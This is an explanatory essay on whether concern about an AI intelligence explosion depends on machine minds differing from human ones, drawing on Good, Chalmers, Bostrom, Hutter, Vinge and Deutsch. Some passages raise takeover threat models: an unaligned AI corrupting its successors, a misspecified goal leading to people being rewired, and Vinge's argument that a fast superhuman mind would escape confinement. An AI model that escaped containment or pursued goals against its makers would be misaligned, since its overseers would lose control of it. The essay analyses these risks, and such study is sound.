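# Does Concern About an AI Intelligence Explosion Depend on Machine Minds Being Unlike Human Minds?

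## The question and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which intelligent systems improve themselves or their successors, and each round of improvement makes the next one larger or faster. The British mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good was writing about machines, and most of the worry since then has been that AI systems will take over the work of building better AI systems, their abilities will grow far beyond what people can follow, and people will lose control of the result. But the definition covers any intelligent system that can work on intelligence, including humans, who have studied intelligence for more than a century without setting off an explosion among themselves. The significance of that fact depends on how far, and in what respect, machine minds resemble human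 ones.

### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The reasoning from there is short:

1. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities of people.
2. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at all such activities, so it can design better machines than people can.
3. If people designed that machine, then it can design one better than itself.
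4. The better machine can do the same in its turn, and so can each one after it.

Good left the third step implicit. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers stated it explicitly and added that the sequence follows only if every machine does what it is capable of doing.

Good concluded that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The full passage, reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, adds the proviso that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", so control was part of the subject from the start, alongside speed. People usually leave the proviso out. Chalmers cut the quotation off just before it, as did the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works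 on the dangers of superintelligent AI.

Good thought that designers would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought. He expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and wrote that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". Machines would then design later generations, on principles that Good declined to guess. The original argument therefore starts from a brain-like machine but leaves open whether later machines would resemble the brain. Good also expected the first machine by 2000. That forecast was wrong, but none of the four steps specifies a date.

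Chalmers restated the argument using three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He claimed that AI will come, that AI+ will follow within decades, and AI++ within decades after that, unless disaster, lack of will or deliberate prevention intervenes.

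Chalmers also separated the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines get faster without becoming more intelligent. Suppose that machines of human ability design computer processors, and that two years of their work, as they experience it, doubles processor speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed has passed every finite level. Chalmers granted that physics would stop this process at some point, but perhaps only far beyond human capacity.

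### Related terms

Recursive self-improvement means using intelligent systems to improve the next generation of such systems, whether or not growth then explodes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term to everything from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. By this definition, the process has already begun, since AI systems have found better methods for training neural networks and have helped write the code of new AI systems. The word "self" is used loosely, because a system may improve a successor rather than itself. Salvaggio (2026) questions this loose usage in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* and doubts that progress on tasks with automatically checkable answers brings the other abilities that a self-sustaining loop would need.

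Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which gives governments time to react, while his fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. Some critics would rather measure takeoff by how much safety work people can do during it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a definition in which takeoff starts earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could automate all of them.

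A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field, but writers differ on how capable it must be. Chalmers compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse, which suggests a large difference between individual minds. Bostrom's "strong" superintelligence has to exceed the combined intellectual resources of present-day humanity, which is partly a matter of quantity. Billions of fast copies of one excellent scientist might meet Bostrom's standard without meeting Chalmers's.

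MIRI borrows a working definition of intelligence from the AI researcher Shane Legg: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition covers the results an agent achieves, whatever method it uses. IQ is a narrower measure that ranks people against each other. The average score is 100, and someone one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above average scores 115, as Brin (2013) explains in *The Flynn Effect*. Such a scale stops being meaningful well before superintelligence. The AI researcher Beren (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, discusses genetically selected people with IQs in the 300s. Those scores are more than thirteen standard deviations above the mean, where there is nobody to compare them with.

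A large language model, the kind of AI system at the centre of the current debate, is a program trained on a vast amount of human writing to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further. In one method, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training reinforces whatever text led to right answers. Salvaggio credits this method with much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics.

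*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives four reasons to fear such a loop. AI abilities could outrun safety research and society's capacity to respond. Bigger jumps between successive models would remove the chance to learn from moderately powerful systems that cause moderate harm. A leading developer could turn a lead of a few months into a winner-takes-all advantage. And a single "unaligned" AI, meaning one whose goals are not those its makers wanted, could corrupt every system that comes after it. The first three reasons are about the pace of progress, and only the last is about an AI's goals.

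### Four meanings of "different"

People who call machine intelligence different from human intelligence may be referring to its thoughts, architecture, physical base or goals.

The boldest claim is that a superintelligence might have thoughts no human could ever understand, just as a mouse could never grasp why there is no largest prime number, however long it was taught. This would be a difference in kind, which more speed, memory, time or thinkers could not make up, rather than a difference of degree, which they could. Nobody can give an example of such a thought, because anyone who understood it well enough to present it would show that humans can think it. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) denies that such thoughts exist, arguing that all thinking is computation and any universal computer can emulate any other.

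Architecture is the way a system does its thinking, and a chess engine is the standard example. As Deutsch describes it, the tree of possible continuations is far too large to search, so the program's designers confine the search ever more narrowly to branches likely to end in checkmate or, failing that, a draw. A grandmaster looks at far fewer positions, and may decide in mid-game to play for an amusing configuration of pieces. In 2013, a reader of the economics site Econlib noted that inexpensive chess programs were already rated above 3000, while the greatest grandmasters had reached about 2800. The program works differently from a grandmaster and plays better, but a patient amateur can replay its winning line move by move, and no single move is beyond human comprehension.

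A mind's physical base is whatever it runs on. A whole brain emulation is a hypothetical software copy of a particular human brain that thinks as that person does. Its thoughts, architecture and goals would be human, and only its physical base would differ. That change alone could matter a great deal. Good guessed that computers might signal a million times faster than the brain (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*), and MIRI imagines an emulation running at a million times human speed. Such a copy would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds. (MIRI gives 31 years of thinking in one second, which is too high by a factor of about a thousand.) Speed is one of several digital advantages, meaning what a mind gains from running as software, whatever its way of thinking. Beren lists others that brains lack: an operator can pause an AI, return it to an earlier saved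 state, edit it, or copy it perfectly and set the copies to work in parallel.

A system's goals are the outcomes it tries to bring about. In MIRI's example, a superintelligence instructed to maximise human happiness might find it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build a world that suits them as they are. The problem here is the goal, which a machine could have while reasoning just as a person does. Some people also have appalling goals.

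A mind can differ from ordinary human minds in some of these ways but not others. An emulation, when first switched on, differs from its original only in physical base. A genetically enhanced person with a taste for domination differs from the neighbours in goals and degree of ability but shares their biology. Much of the disagreement about the intelligence explosion comes from treating evidence for one kind of difference as evidence for another. MIRI, for instance, moves from the claim that human minds are a tiny dot in the space of possible mind designs to the claim that a superintelligent machine would probably not share human motives. The first claim concerns architecture and the second concerns goals. The inference may be sound, and a language model trained on human writing is an obvious case to test it on. It is just as easy to infer too much from a similarity. Showing that a machine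 can have no thoughts closed to humans does not show anything about its speed or its aims.

### Three conclusions from likeness

Suppose that human and machine intelligence share the same basic properties. Writers have drawn three conclusions from this.

One argument is that machines will not undergo an intelligence explosion because humans have not. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), points out that billions of human brains have come and gone and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself. The economist Bryan Caplan similarly argued on Econlib that clever adults do not make themselves cleverer, even when they devote their lives to studying intelligence.

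Deutsch concludes that humans will keep pace, because the technology that speeds up machine thought will speed up human thought as well.

The remaining conclusion is that both an AI and a biological intelligence explosion would be dangerous. *The biological intelligence explosion* describes genetic engineers who raise their own intelligence and so become better at genetic engineering. The concerns it raises are similar to those about AI, though milder in some respects. Beren thinks aligning enhanced humans would be harder than aligning AI.

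These positions conflict less than they seem to. Chollet and Caplan are making forecasts, while the claim of equal danger is conditional, so someone could believe that neither explosion will happen and that either would be a disaster if it did. Keeping pace with artificial minds also would not by itself make people safe. Deutsch himself says that such minds could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", and his proposed protection is an open society that gives them full rights and membership.

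The three conclusions also depend on different kinds of likeness. Inferring from the human record that machines will stall assumes that machines are no better placed than people to rework their own minds, which is largely a question of physical base. On this point, one reader replied to Caplan that people with high IQs have no powerful way to modify how their brains work, whereas a machine with access to its source code does. Deutsch's conclusion requires that human and machine thoughts be alike, and that technology even out differences in speed and memory. The claim of equal danger requires that human goals be no safer than a machine's, or that human minds be no easier to control. Humans and machines may therefore be alike in the way one conclusion requires but not in the way another does.

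## What the argument for an intelligence explosion assumes about minds

Chalmers's argument has one premise for each of his three levels: AI will come, perhaps only after centuries; AI+ will follow soon after; and AI++, as far above the best human mind as that mind is above a mouse's, will follow soon after that. Each premise has its own supporting argument, so one can ask of each whether it requires machine minds to differ in kind from human minds. Mostly they do not, although the comparison with a mouse complicates the answer for AI++.

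### Reaching human level

The main argument for human-level AI assumes that brains and machines are alike. The brain is a complex system of parts that obey physical laws, which makes it a machine in the relevant sense. People will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its owner's behavior. Anything that behaves like an intelligent person counts as AI, so there will be AI. Chalmers also argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

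The argument from evolution is weaker. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence may be extraordinarily unlikely to evolve. Anyone who considers the question must live where it did evolve, so its evolution on Earth is poor evidence that it was easy. In a later reply to commentaries on his paper, Chalmers agreed that such doubts leave emulation as the primary argument, though the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses suggests that luck was not the only factor.

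A difference in kind would undermine this premise. People who reject it tend to think human minds have something machines cannot have. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answered that if nature can put such processes into a brain, engineers may be able to put them into an artificial system. The philosopher John Searle holds that an emulation might lack a mind even if it behaved exactly like its original. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, since systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything.

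### Going beyond human level

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. So do ordinary programming and artificial evolution, in which a computer develops programs through variation and selection.

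Human reproduction also reliably creates human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible. Chalmers notes that having better sex does not produce cleverer babies, though genetic engineering might change this. This contrast between people and machines is about how each comes into existence, and it would remain even if they thought in exactly the same way. The premise also requires only a difference of degree, since a system slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent human would be AI+.

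An opponent could say that humans are already as intelligent as any mind can be, or that greater intelligence is possible but hard to reach from ours. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached such a limit. His reply is reasonable but not decisive, because nobody knows which minds are possible or how hard they are to reach.

### The proportionality thesis

The argument for the last premise is a more precise version of Good's. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator, which may be human. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by some amount δ. Suppose that any system that surpasses its maker by at least δ can design a successor that surpasses it by at least δ. AI₁ can then build AI₂, which can build AI₃, and enough of these steps lead to AI++. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate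 increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

The argument for an intelligence explosion depends heavily on this thesis. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers also considers a sequence in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains never compound to more than about 21%. The thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems are not always better designers.

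Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference between their minds is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. One inventor is weak evidence for a general law, but the example shows what sort of evidence the thesis needs. Turing and the average person have the same kind of brain, so the comparison is about how much a difference of degree can achieve. Chalmers later regretted that none of the commentators had concentrated on the thesis, since he thought the success of the argument might largely depend on it. Researchers have since used feedback models to try to quantify the relationship.

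The argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. Chalmers showed that it works for any ability that helps its possessor build systems with more of that ability. Programming may be one such ability. If people can write a program that programs better than they do, and each new program can write a better one, programming ability will explode. Other abilities will increase too only if they are linked to programming ability. An explosion in programming might bring one in science but do little for wisdom, and a machine could be dangerous or useless depending on which other abilities improved.

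Chalmers describes AI++ as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He saw that even an endless series of increases might never add up to a gap as large as the one between AI+ and AI++, so he defined δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. On this definition, AI++ has much more of what people already have. But a mouse may lack something that no multiple of mouse intelligence would supply. If AI++ must exceed humans in that way, the sequence has to include a change in kind, and steady 10% gains do not show that it can.

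The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that AI++ would need a more powerful class of computation than ordinary computers can perform, and that ordinary computers could never create it. Chalmers replied that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all fall within the same class as ordinary computers. He added that Bringsjord had given no reason to think humans are near the top of that class, so AI++ could fall within it too.

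The argument so far doesn't imply that the process will be fast. To justify "soon", Chalmers added the assumption that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain. The speed of the explosion therefore follows from an assumption about hardware rather than from the claims about thinking.

A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks applied the same reasoning to people. A superteacher would be someone we teach to surpass all existing teachers. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubted that anyone could train the first superteacher, and suspected that the brain's limited capacity would bring diminishing returns. A defender of the intelligence explosion has to show that AI design avoids both problems. More hardware and editable software are plausible ways to avoid them,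 and neither requires thoughts that humans could not have.

### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) distinguished three ways a mind could far exceed ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but several orders of magnitude faster, so by definition it need not differ from a human mind in kind. At 10,000 times human speed it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

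A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a scientist of Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them at once. MegaEarth's inhabitants are all ordinary humans, so this example also involves no minds that differ in kind from ours.

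Larger numbers of people may not achieve so much. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, points out that ten people looking for a fact on the internet find it only a little sooner than one does, while a person working ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time. One commenter counted significant advances in science and technology, calculated that the number per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. A graphene physicist replied that the easy experiments run out, and that each of their own had been harder than the last. Either explanation would limit progress on MegaEarth, but only the second would limit a single very fast mind as much.

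A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom explains the idea with examples of minds that lack abilities most people have. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people do, and people have trained chimpanzees and dolphins intensively, yet none of these animals has complex language or makes long-term plans as people do. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise simple tunes but function normally in most other respects. These cases suggest that particular talents depend on particular circuits. All humans may lack the circuits for some other talents, perhaps ones as valuable as language.

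Quality superintelligence is the only one of the three forms that might involve a difference in kind, and Bostrom is cautious even about that. He says some problems would be beyond other minds "for all practical purposes", which is a weaker claim than saying they are beyond them in principle. He also allows that a speed superintelligence might solve some of the problems that defeat a loosely organised crowd. He thinks any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, and so could humans, if they can build any of them. Quality superintelligence may therefore first be built by minds that are only fast or numerous.

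### What a mind gains from software

Bostrom's earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, left open what a superintelligence would be physically made of, and allowed even cultured brain tissue. But computers have large advantages over brains. The table draws on ten that Bostrom listed in his 2014 book, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. The last column shows which of these advantages an early emulation of a particular person would have. Bostrom discusses emulations under editing and memory sharing, and the other entries follow from what an emulation is.

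| Advantage | Human brain | Digital mind | Early emulation of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of components | Neurons fire at up to about 200 times a second | About 2 billion cycles a second, or 10 million times faster | Yes, though the gain in thinking speed depends on the cost of the simulation |
| Speed of internal signals | Up to 120 metres a second | Up to the speed of light, 2.5 million times faster | Yes |
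| Size | Just under 100 billion neurons, inside a skull | A warehouse or larger | Only if someone enlarges the emulated brain |
| Working memory | Four or five items | Expandable | Only after editing |
| Long-term memory | About a billion bits, on one estimate | More than 100 times as much in a cheap smartphone | Only after editing |
| Endurance | Tires in hours, decays over decades | No comparable limit | Yes, if operators restore a rested copy |
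| Editing | Difficult and risky | Easy to try and to reverse | Yes |
| Copying | Slow, and each child starts from nothing | Fast and exact | Yes |
| Shared goals | Hard to achieve in large groups | Copies can share one goal | Yes, at least at first |
| Memory sharing | Years of teaching | Copies can exchange data files | No |
| Special circuits for programming or engineering | None | Designers can add them | Only after editing |

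A machine with components 10 million times faster than neurons would not necessarily think 10 million times faster, because the brain makes up for slow neurons by running enormous numbers of them in parallel. Bostrom says in his list that the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of computers at the time. Sotala, in a survey of the advantages of digital minds, cites an estimate that an emulation would need between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ calculations a second. A computer that could run a person at 10 million times normal speed if the lowest figure is right would run them only at normal speed if the highest is right.

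Communication may be the greatest contrast. The machine-learning researcher Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, divides how fast a mind computes by how fast it can communicate, and calls the result its "embodiment factor":

| | Desktop computer | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | About 10¹⁰ calculations a second | About 10¹⁸ calculations a second |
| Communicating | About 10⁹ bits a second | About 100 bits a second |
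| Embodiment factor | About 10 | About 10¹⁶ |

People can communicate almost none of what happens in their heads, whereas a computer can share much of what it computes. Lawrence thinks this is why people put so much effort into modelling one another. Someone who silently makes a bereaved partner's favourite hot drink conveys a great deal in very few bits, because each already knows so much about the other.

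These figures are rough. The human computing figure estimates the computing needed to simulate a brain, which may be far more than the brain's useful work, and Lawrence puts a question mark beside it. The figure for human communication is better supported. Lawrence (2026) uses 2,000 bits a minute, or about 33 a second, and a 2025 study in *Neuron* found that human thought proceeds at about 10 bits a second. The contrast would remain if any of these numbers changed by a factor of ten, or even a thousand.

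Lawrence calls this the fundamental difference between human and machine intelligence, but it is a difference of degree, since a faster channel would remove it. It mainly affects groups. A human research team loses most of what each member works out, while copies of a program that pool their data every hour could lose very little. Many such copies might achieve things that MegaEarth's 700,000 Einsteins could not if they all talked at 100 bits a second.

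### Whole brain emulation as a test case

Whole brain emulation separates the effects of running a mind on a computer from the effects of thinking differently from humans, because it changes only the hardware. *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson, is based on this assumption. In its scenario, owners can copy emulated people and run them at a thousand times human speed or a thousandth of it, but nobody understands brains well enough to reorganise them beyond a few tweaks.

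An emulation of an average person would satisfy the premise that human-level AI will come, since it is human-level AI by definition. The next premise is harder to satisfy because Chalmers doubts that emulation is an extendible method. Beyond a certain point, a better emulation is only a more faithful copy, so a perfect emulation of Einstein would be no more intelligent than Einstein. Running it faster would not help, since Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. Emulation alone therefore never reaches AI+, and the sequence that leads to AI++ cannot start.

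Brain emulation could still help people find an extendible method. At a thousand times human speed, a team of emulated AI researchers would do 30 years of thinking in 11 days. They could also experiment on copies of themselves, adding neurons to one region of the cortex and discarding the copies that got worse. Chalmers expects one of these routes to lead to AI+. If it does, the proportionality thesis applies as before. The emulated researchers would have human thoughts throughout, but the systems they designed might not.

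Chalmers argues that even if the search fails and human intelligence turns out to be close to the limit, speed and numbers alone would produce something close to AI++. If a being could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, achieved in five years, it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs.

The example assumes a generous speed-up. Fitting five years into a second requires thinking about 160 million times faster, while processors are only 10 million times faster than neurons. Much of the project's time also went into building reactors and factories, which faster thinking alone would not speed up. But even a more modest speed-up would fit years of planning into an afternoon, which is enough to worry any opponent.

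Emulation is far behind as a practical route to AI. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems demonstrated a software replica of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections, that walks and grooms in a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the replica cannot form memories because the model has no rules by which experience changes the connections. A human emulation with that defect could not do research. The human brain also has more than half a million times as many neurons as a fly's.

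Google Research has since described a map of a male fly's complete brain in *A connectomics milestone*, but a comparable map of a human brain would not be enough to emulate one. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* explains that emulation also requires recordings of the living brain at work, and that the non-invasive methods doctors use on people cannot pick out individual neurons. Stanford researchers plan to spend five years collecting data to train a "digital twin" of the human brain, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it would be feasible or useful.

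Hanson expected emulations to arrive when other AI research was less than halfway to human level. Instead, other AI research has come first, and today's leading systems come from machine learning, which Chalmers lists as an extendible method. The extension premise is therefore better supported than it would be if emulation had come first.

Enhancing living brains is another route. An enhanced person might discover enhancements that nobody else could, and use them to discover more, so the argument for an explosion also applies to humans. Chalmers expects this to be "at best a first stage", because a biological core limits speed and perhaps the kinds of thinking available. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Hutter (2012) similarly expects that if more and more computing hardware were attached to a brain, the explosion would happen in the hardware and the brain would become superfluous.

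### When everyone speeds up together

Hutter asks what an explosion would be like for minds living in a virtual world, perhaps copies of human minds, on computers that keep getting faster. If the extra computing power speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, their lives feel the same as before. They notice only that the outside world seems to slow down and, in the mathematical limit, stop. This is a speed explosion without any increase in the inhabitants' intelligence.

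Using the extra computing power to create more inhabitants instead leaves each one as intelligent as before, although a larger society may invent things sooner. Speeding up the inhabitants but not their surroundings gives them more time to think between events, so they make better decisions. Hutter suspects that this gain has a limit too, since there is only so much to conclude from a fixed amount of information. For example, a sped-up scientist waiting for the result of a slow experiment would soon run out of new conclusions to draw from the data already available.

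People outside might not recognise an intelligence explosion either. At first they could record events in the virtual world and replay them slowly, but their recordings would fall ever further behind. The inhabitants would also have good reason to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise. So the inhabitants could become incomprehensible to outsiders even if a human could follow all their thoughts.

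Chalmers thinks the explosion would be easier to notice than this. Some processes would probably remain at their old speed and serve as a clock, and improvements in the inhabitants' algorithms would show up as changes in what they could do. He concedes that the line between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, as the instant Manhattan Project shows. Outsiders might also notice because, if the virtual world grows by turning more and more matter into computers, Hutter expects it to compete with them for resources and win. That danger comes from growth and competition, so it would exist even if every inhabitant were a copy of an ordinary person.

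Hutter also considers whether intelligence has an upper limit. One formal measure scores an agent between zero and one by how well it achieves goals across all computable environments, and a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No real computer can run AIXI, but real agents could approach it. If humans were already near the limit, more advanced minds would differ from us mainly in speed and information, and we could understand their world if it were replayed slowly. Hutter doubts that humans are that close to the limit but cannot rule it out.

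### Vinge's comparison with animals

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) made the much bolder claim that once machines more intelligent than humans exist, the future will differ from human history as much as people differ from animals.

Vinge's reasoning for this comparison is about speed. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does by trying out possibilities in their heads. Machines will run such trials faster still. If humans differ from animals in how fast they solve problems, a second gap of the same size requires only faster machines, and Vinge's comparison is compatible with everything that emulations could do.

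Elsewhere in the essay, however, Vinge separates "weak superhumanity", which is human thought at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", which is more than that. He asks the reader to imagine a dog's mind running very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" The expected answer is no, so a fast human mind might fall just as far short of strong superhumanity. This is a full difference in kind, and it contradicts the suggestion that a sufficiently fast group of humans would compare to us as we compare to dogs.

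The example of a sped-up dog is a good argument that speed cannot make up for every difference between minds, but it is weaker evidence that anything could stand above humans as humans stand above dogs. Vinge admits that it is hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, and Bostrom cannot clearly identify the problems that only a quality superintelligence could solve. Hutter extrapolates from worms to dogs to humans and sees no good reason for the series to stop with us. But if humans have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, and can work through any line of reasoning given enough time and paper, then the limits of a sped-up dog are not evidence that a sped-up human would have similar limits.

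Vinge's case for alarm does not depend on whether machine minds are unlike human minds. He imagines an ordinary person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Vinge argues that the prisoner, given years of their own time, would surely find a way out, and that confining even a weakly superhuman machine is therefore impractical.

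## The argument that every general mind can think the same thoughts

A sped-up dog would still be a dog, but Deutsch argues that a sped-up human would lack nothing a superintelligence has. This is the best-known case for universality, the claim that any general thinker can, given enough time and memory, think whatever any other can. Deutsch's target is the worry that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), machines able to think about anything people can, might be to us as we are to insects. His answer in the 2019 essay takes only a few sentences:

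1. All thinking is computation.
2. A computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate the computations of any other.
3. The human brain is such a computer.
4. So a human brain can think anything an AGI can, subject only to limits of speed and memory.
5. Technology can equalise speed and memory.

The essay only implies the claim about the brain. Deutsch argued for it in Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview. People can simulate a universal computer by doing mental arithmetic, he said, so a brain must be at least as powerful as one, and no known model of computation is more powerful.

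### A universal computer

One simple machine keeps whole numbers in a few boxes and has only three instructions: add one to a box, take one from a box, and jump to another line of the program if a box is empty. To add 3 and 2, it takes one from the second box and adds one to the first until the second is empty. The boxes hold 4 and 1, then 5 and 0. It can multiply by repeating addition. If the boxes can hold numbers of any size, this machine can run any program that any computer can run.

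The box machine needs more than a million operations to multiply 1,000 by 1,000, which a laptop does in one. But given enough time and large enough boxes, it will reach every answer the laptop can. A person with pencil and paper can follow the three instructions too.

The general principle is the Church–Turing thesis. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, states it as the claim that a person with unlimited resources can compute a function of the whole numbers if and only if a Turing machine (Alan Turing's simple mathematical model of a computer) can. Yampolskiy thinks this is why some experts treat human-level intelligence as special rather than as one more point on a scale that runs from worms upwards.

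### From computing to explaining

Deutsch also makes the much larger claim that people are "universal explainers", meaning that they can create an explanation of anything that has one. The Church–Turing thesis is not enough to establish this, because a phone is a universal computer, apart from its limited memory, and does not create explanations. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay by an admirer, nevertheless derives the claim directly from the thesis. Deutsch told Sana that brains, chess engines and language models are all equal as hardware and differ only in their programs. So he needs to show that the human program can produce every explanation.

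Deutsch's argument relies on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that people create new knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Deutsch infers that every thinker, biological or artificial, must create explanations in fundamentally the same way. He concludes in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind as such", only human thinking with more speed and working memory. A commenter reproduces the whole passage beneath the mathematician Olle Häggström's blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022).

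But two minds that both guess and criticise could still differ in which guesses ever occur to them. In *Self-improving AI*, the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall (2007) argues that any system that learns must have an inductive bias, meaning that it favours some hypotheses over others. A stronger bias makes learning faster but narrows what the system can learn. A mind cannot criticise an idea that its biases never let it have. Deutsch would reply that thinkers can revise their methods and aims as they go, so nobody can know in advance which ideas they will never reach. That is probably true, but there may still be ideas they will never reach.

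In the 2022 interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether, even among humans, everyone can explain what the cleverest can. He cited a literacy survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, such differences are in software. He said people lack certain knowledge or don't want it enough to acquire it, just as his own relatives never expected to speak a foreign language until they had to emigrate. Patel thought it simpler to suppose that some people have less cognitive power, and pointed to the similar IQ scores of identical twins who grow up apart. Twin studies can't settle this, because they measure how people differ after ordinary upbringings, while Deutsch's claim is about what anyone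 could learn with unlimited time and the will to do it.

### Following a thought without understanding it

Suppose an AGI discovers a theory that no human understands, and someone prints out its program and works through it by hand. That person carries out every step of the AGI's thinking but may still have no idea what the theory is about. Similarly, in Searle's example, someone who knows no Chinese can follow written rules for arranging Chinese characters into sensible replies. If anyone understands the theory, it is the AGI, and the person only serves as its hardware.

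Deutsch described a milder case from his own field to Sana. Grover's algorithm lets a quantum computer search an unsorted list in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer needs. Deutsch can work through it line by line and prove that it works, but he says he has no intuition for why.

His better reply is that people could connect the extra machinery to their brains instead of working by hand. He asked Patel to imagine someone born without the brain circuits needed for love. He argued that those circuits must be a kind of computer that exchanges signals and chemicals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that did the same would let the person feel love. The same would be true of circuits that give mathematical insight. If thinking is computation, this seems right, but the claim is now about what altered people could think.

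Altering a mind can give it almost any ability. In the same interview, Deutsch guessed that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect, since its brain probably has room for the program. By that standard apes can think whatever we can, yet no actual ape can keep up with us. Deutsch would say that humans already have the program that apes lack, and need only better hardware. He may be right, but his evidence for that comes from Popper's account of knowledge, not from the mathematics of universal computers.

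### A machine's day and a person's lifetime

Limits of "speed or memory capacity" can matter a great deal. A desktop computer that does 10 billion calculations a second, the figure Lawrence uses, does about 8.6 × 10¹⁴ in a day. A person doing one a second, without ever sleeping, would need about 27 million years to do the same number. All eight billion people alive would need about 30 hours, slightly longer than the computer, even if they never stopped and the work divided perfectly between them. If the program used a terabyte of memory, copying its contents out at 3,000 characters a page would fill more than 300 million pages.

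Deutsch accepts that such limits exist. He told Patel that some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of towns, would take humans longer than the age of the universe to solve. Large enough versions would defeat an AGI too, so they give neither an advantage. The desktop computation is different because the machine would finish it by the next day.

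The blogger Axio (2025), in *The Universality Misconception in AI*, objects that no finite system, including a human, is literally universal, so intelligence lies on a continuum. Deutsch can grant the first point, since universality always assumes "given enough memory". But no one with a human lifespan could finish a thought that takes 27 million years, even if it is computable in principle.

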